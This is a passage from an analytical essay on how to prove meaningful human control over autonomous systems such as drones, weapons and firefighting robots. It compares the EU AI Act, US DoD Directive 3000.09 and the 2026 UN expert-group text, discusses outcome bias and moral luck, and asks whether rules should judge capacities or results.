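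In the first nine situations, participants with a single option made the most accurate decisions, and those with two, four or six options did about equally well. The people with the least control therefore had the best outcomes, because a system that the researchers had made perfectly accurate had in effect decided for them. An inspector who ranked the four groups by how rarely the drone crashed would have put the group with no meaningful choice first.

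Faas and colleagues did not test outcome bias, because every participant experienced a crash at the end. Researchers could test it by showing observers the same recording of a robot operator and varying only whether the victim survived. If observers rated the operator's control lower after a death, only the ending could have caused the difference.

### Blame, moral luck and evidence

Baron and Hershey's participants agreed that outcomes should not affect how they rated a decision, but whether outcomes should affect blame is more controversial. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term *moral luck* in 1976 for cases where how we judge a person morally seems to depend on things beyond their control. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he cannot stop in time and kills a child who runs into the road, he will blame himself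 for the death, but if no child appears, he has far less to reproach himself with, though he was just as negligent. Nagel saw this as a paradox because we also believe that people are not to blame for what they cannot control. Others accept that results may properly affect blame even when people had the same control.

The operator's two laps in Tempe come close to Nagel's example. People who accept moral luck can blame her more for the second lap, when a woman died, than for the first, while people who reject it will say she deserved the same blame for equally careless supervision on both. Neither position gives a reason to think she had less control on the second lap. The pedestrian's presence changed what her inattention caused, but the evidence about her attention came from the camera and would have been the same on an empty road.

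Institutions can keep the two questions apart. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over an accident. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor, without deciding who deserved punishment. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that Uber or the operator later faced proceedings in both criminal and civil law. A homicide charge requires a death, but the death does not show how much control the accused had.

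A liability verdict does not measure control. Participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop distinguished nominal liability, where somebody is accountable under a rule, from real responsibility. If the driver is always liable under the rule, a court can hold a driver liable for a crash that no driver could have prevented, and the manufacturer may never learn that its design left drivers too little time to react.

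A brigade that wants to know how much control an operator had could give the logs, video and interview to an assessor who does not know whether the victims survived. The assessor would rate the operator's control before learning the outcome. A death alone should not change the rating, but the assessor would have reason to change it if, for example, the death led somebody to discover that the override had been broken all along.

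## What rules on human control ask for as proof

Most rules on human control mainly concern what people and machines are able to do, with results as supporting evidence. An assessor who rates an operator without knowing whether the victims survived therefore does roughly what these rules require.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, including those for triage in emergency care. The 25 January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

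| Text | What people must be able to do | What the system must do | Results that somebody must collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Understand, override and stop the system | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and keep logs | Performance data during use; reports of serious incidents |
| US directive | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Work as expected in realistic conditions | Test results before and after changes |
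| UN rolling text, December 2025 | Assess legal duties; anticipate and control effects | Leave its mission parameters essentially unchanged unless a human intervenes | Test results; investigations of possible violations |

### The European and American rules

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer must catch.

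Under other parts of the Act, providers must gather and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten if somebody died. These outcome data may not reveal a failure of oversight. If a nurse accepts every recommendation from a triage system, there is no incident to report as long as no patient comes to harm. The performance data are supposed to let the provider check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight, but a provider who records only the system's accuracy can't tell whether the oversight requirement is met.

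The US directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026), a legal scholar, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it leaves to the operator is a human one. The directive does not define "appropriate". US officials have explained that it does not require manual control of the weapon; they mean broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

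The directive also requires results from realistic tests. The weapon must work as expected against opponents who adapt to it, and it must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the engagement or request further instructions. A weapon that hits the right target in every trial has passed an important test of reliability, but the hits are weaker evidence of the commander's judgement, because a commander who knew nothing about the target area would have got the same results.

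### The United Nations text

The rolling text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. Nearly all the measures it lists concern capacities or limits on use. A human must assess the legal obligations. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects, for example by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. Someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon must be able to neutralise itself.

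A rule can refer to a weapon's effects without making compliance depend on the actual outcome. For example, states may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. If a commander launches such a weapon and it happens to destroy only an enemy radar, the attack still breaks the rule, because nobody could have anticipated that result.

The experts revised the text several times in 2026, and some of the changes affect what a state would have to prove. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the group had dropped a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. The July draft again included a similar requirement, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of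 Governmental Experts* (2026). That draft also asked for tests in "realistic and variable" environments, but a United Nations transcript of the September session shows one delegation asking for the word "realistic" to be restored to the clause on simulations.

The requirement about understanding also changed. The December version told states to ensure that people *understand* a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the revised draft would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript of the meeting of 3 September). That is easier to prove, since a clear manual might be enough. But the tracing condition requires somebody who does understand the system, which a clear manual does not guarantee.

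The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. The chair stressed that a weapon's capability determines whether it meets the description, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that has never been used can therefore meet it.

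States still disagree about what the references to control mean. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye referred on the last day of the session to "control and human judgment", a word order that could leave room for control by software. Türkiye also said that these references create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and no duty of constant direct control.

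Even if Türkiye is right, a state could not defend an attack by its results alone. The existing rule on proportionality compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg reasoned similarly in 1948 about General Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. The troops did not come, but the tribunal acquitted him on this charge because, on the information he had, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary.

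The September text is not binding. A review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with it but produced no mandate for a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open.

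### Control before and after the mission

All three texts cover more than the moment of action, and so does research on military teams. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. Only the last few stages are visible from outside. The researchers distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, which they exercise while it is happening. For example, a commander can set a rule before takeoff that a surveillance drone must not fly low over civilians, or an operator can send the drone higher when civilians appear on the screen.

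A mission's outcome is evidence about prior control only if the mission tested the earlier decision. If the drone meets no civilians, its flight doesn't show whether the commander's instruction works. The log will also contain no human commands about altitude, so an inspector who looked only at the log might wrongly conclude that no human had controlled the drone.

Prior decisions can also go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Suppose a commander puts the bus on a weapon's target list while soldiers are using it. If the weapon strikes that afternoon, it hits a military target, but with the same list and software it might hit a bus full of civilians the next morning. The afternoon's success would not reveal that nobody could update the list. The ICRC wants to restrict these weapons to objects that are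 military by nature, such as tanks and radars, which makes this kind of error much less likely.

The human–machine team may change from one mission to the next. Sari observes in EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the component that spots a target, the one that confirms it and the one that attacks it may all change with the circumstances. Evidence that an operator understood one combination may not apply to another. A software update has a similar effect, which is why the rolling text calls for a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects its targets.

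Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that designers state the conditions under which a system behaves acceptably and keep the system within those conditions. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles, operates autonomously only on open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Its record there would be poor evidence about human control in a crowded harbour.

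They also recommend evaluating control repeatedly in the laboratory, with scenarios in which things go wrong, because moral failures in the field are too harmful to rely on for learning. In one of their projects, eight soldiers worked with search-and-rescue robots in virtual reality. The soldiers said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some added that they should not have to approve many of the robot's actions to stay in control. The team therefore made a lower communication load a requirement for the next design, a need they would probably not have discovered by counting rescued victims.

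The six dimensions of control that Boardman and Butcher's NATO team proposed can likewise be checked at different stages. The designer largely determines how much time the firefighting robot's operator has to decide, training determines how well the operator understands the robot, and the brigade's orders determine how free the operator is to overrule it. A weakness in any of these may be present from the day the brigade buys the robot. A note for a SIPRI event, on the UN disarmament office's page about the experts' meetings (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify how people and machines will interact. If a brigade leaves this out of the contract, its operators may be unable to make up for it later.

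### A stop button that works too late

On paper, a developer could meet Article 14's requirement that an overseer be able to stop the system. Suppose the Act applies to a firefighting robot, and the manufacturer submits these results. In all 50 trials on a test bench, the robot halted safely half a second after somebody pressed the stop button. In 500 simulated fires, it made ten dangerous mistakes, five of which injured somebody, so 99 percent of the fires ended without an injury. Every operator has signed a form confirming that they have read the manual.

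But the robot acts three seconds after it announces a decision. An operator needs about five seconds to read and judge the message and another second to press the button. The radio link from inside a concrete building adds one more second, and the robot takes half a second to halt. That makes 7.5 seconds, 4.5 too late, so the operators could not have prevented any of the ten mistakes. Preventing all ten would have raised the share of fires without an injury only from 99 to 100 percent, so an inspector who required 98 percent would approve the robot whether or not its operators could stop it in time.

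Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-option* for a control that only seems to let a person influence a system, such as a broken stop button. The button in the earlier example works, but it is still a pseudo-option. If somebody died, people might well blame the operator for not pressing it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of this danger, known as a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person is blamed for a fault in the design.

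The better reading is probably that the robot breaches Article 14 anyway, because the article requires oversight to be effective, but its clause on stopping gives no time limit. The UN rolling text does address timing. It calls for deactivation "in a timely manner", but doesn't specify how many seconds that means.

The inspector could expose the fault by asking for other evidence:

- logs that show when the robot announced each decision, when the operator pressed the button, when the robot halted and when it would otherwise have acted
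- trials with planted mistakes, at moments the operator does not expect and over a radio link as slow as the one in a burning building
- the same trials with the button disconnected, to see whether just as many mistakes go ahead

The last comparison is the most direct, because if disconnecting the button makes no difference even when the robot is wrong, the good results cannot be due to anyone using the button.

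The manufacturer could then make the robot wait longer. An eight-second pause before every decision might lead to deaths in a fast fire, so it would make more sense to pause only before morally sensitive decisions that nobody can reverse.

### The case for judging by results

Someone who favours rules based on results could object that requirements about capacities leave out what matters to people in a burning building, which is whether they get out. Injuries are also hard to hide, whereas any company can claim that its operators understand their robot. Requirements about capacities also tend to turn into lists of features and certificates, as the stop button example shows.

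The research gives this objection considerable support. Sterz and colleagues report that critics, above all Ben Green, find little evidence that people can reliably improve on an automated system's decisions and fear that human oversight may make flawed systems look legitimate. Green wants evidence that people can do the job before a rule relies on them. Capacities are also difficult to inspect. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that no simple checklist can capture the design of meaningful human control, and they contrast it with chemical weapons. An inspector can detect a banned substance, but control depends on how people, technology and circumstances fit together.

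Rules about results also leave designers free to find better solutions. A rule that requires a stop button, by contrast, could do harm if a robot stopped on a staircase and blocked the way out.

However, results are easier to fake than the objection implies. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. A robot manufacturer could get good results without cheating in this way, by choosing easy fires. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their AI systems. A provider can choose a convenient pass mark for results as easily as a convenient checklist. Results are hard to fake only if somebody independent chooses the situations and counts every one.

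Bad outcomes may come too late to be useful as evidence. If a robot's mistakes kill an average of one person per 10,000 missions and a brigade carries out 50 missions a year, the brigade can expect to wait 200 years for the first death. But an inspector can find out before the first mission if the operator has only three seconds to do something that takes seven.

The objection is most convincing as a demand that people demonstrate their capacities instead of asserting them. For example, a rule could require operators to stop at least 18 of 20 planted mistakes before the robot acts. This result can be observed, and the robot cannot achieve it for the operators if it has no other safeguard against those mistakes. The five experts' doubts about pass marks would apply to the number 18, and an independent body would need to choose the mistakes. The test would not show whether operators know what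 they would have to answer for, so somebody would still have to ask them.
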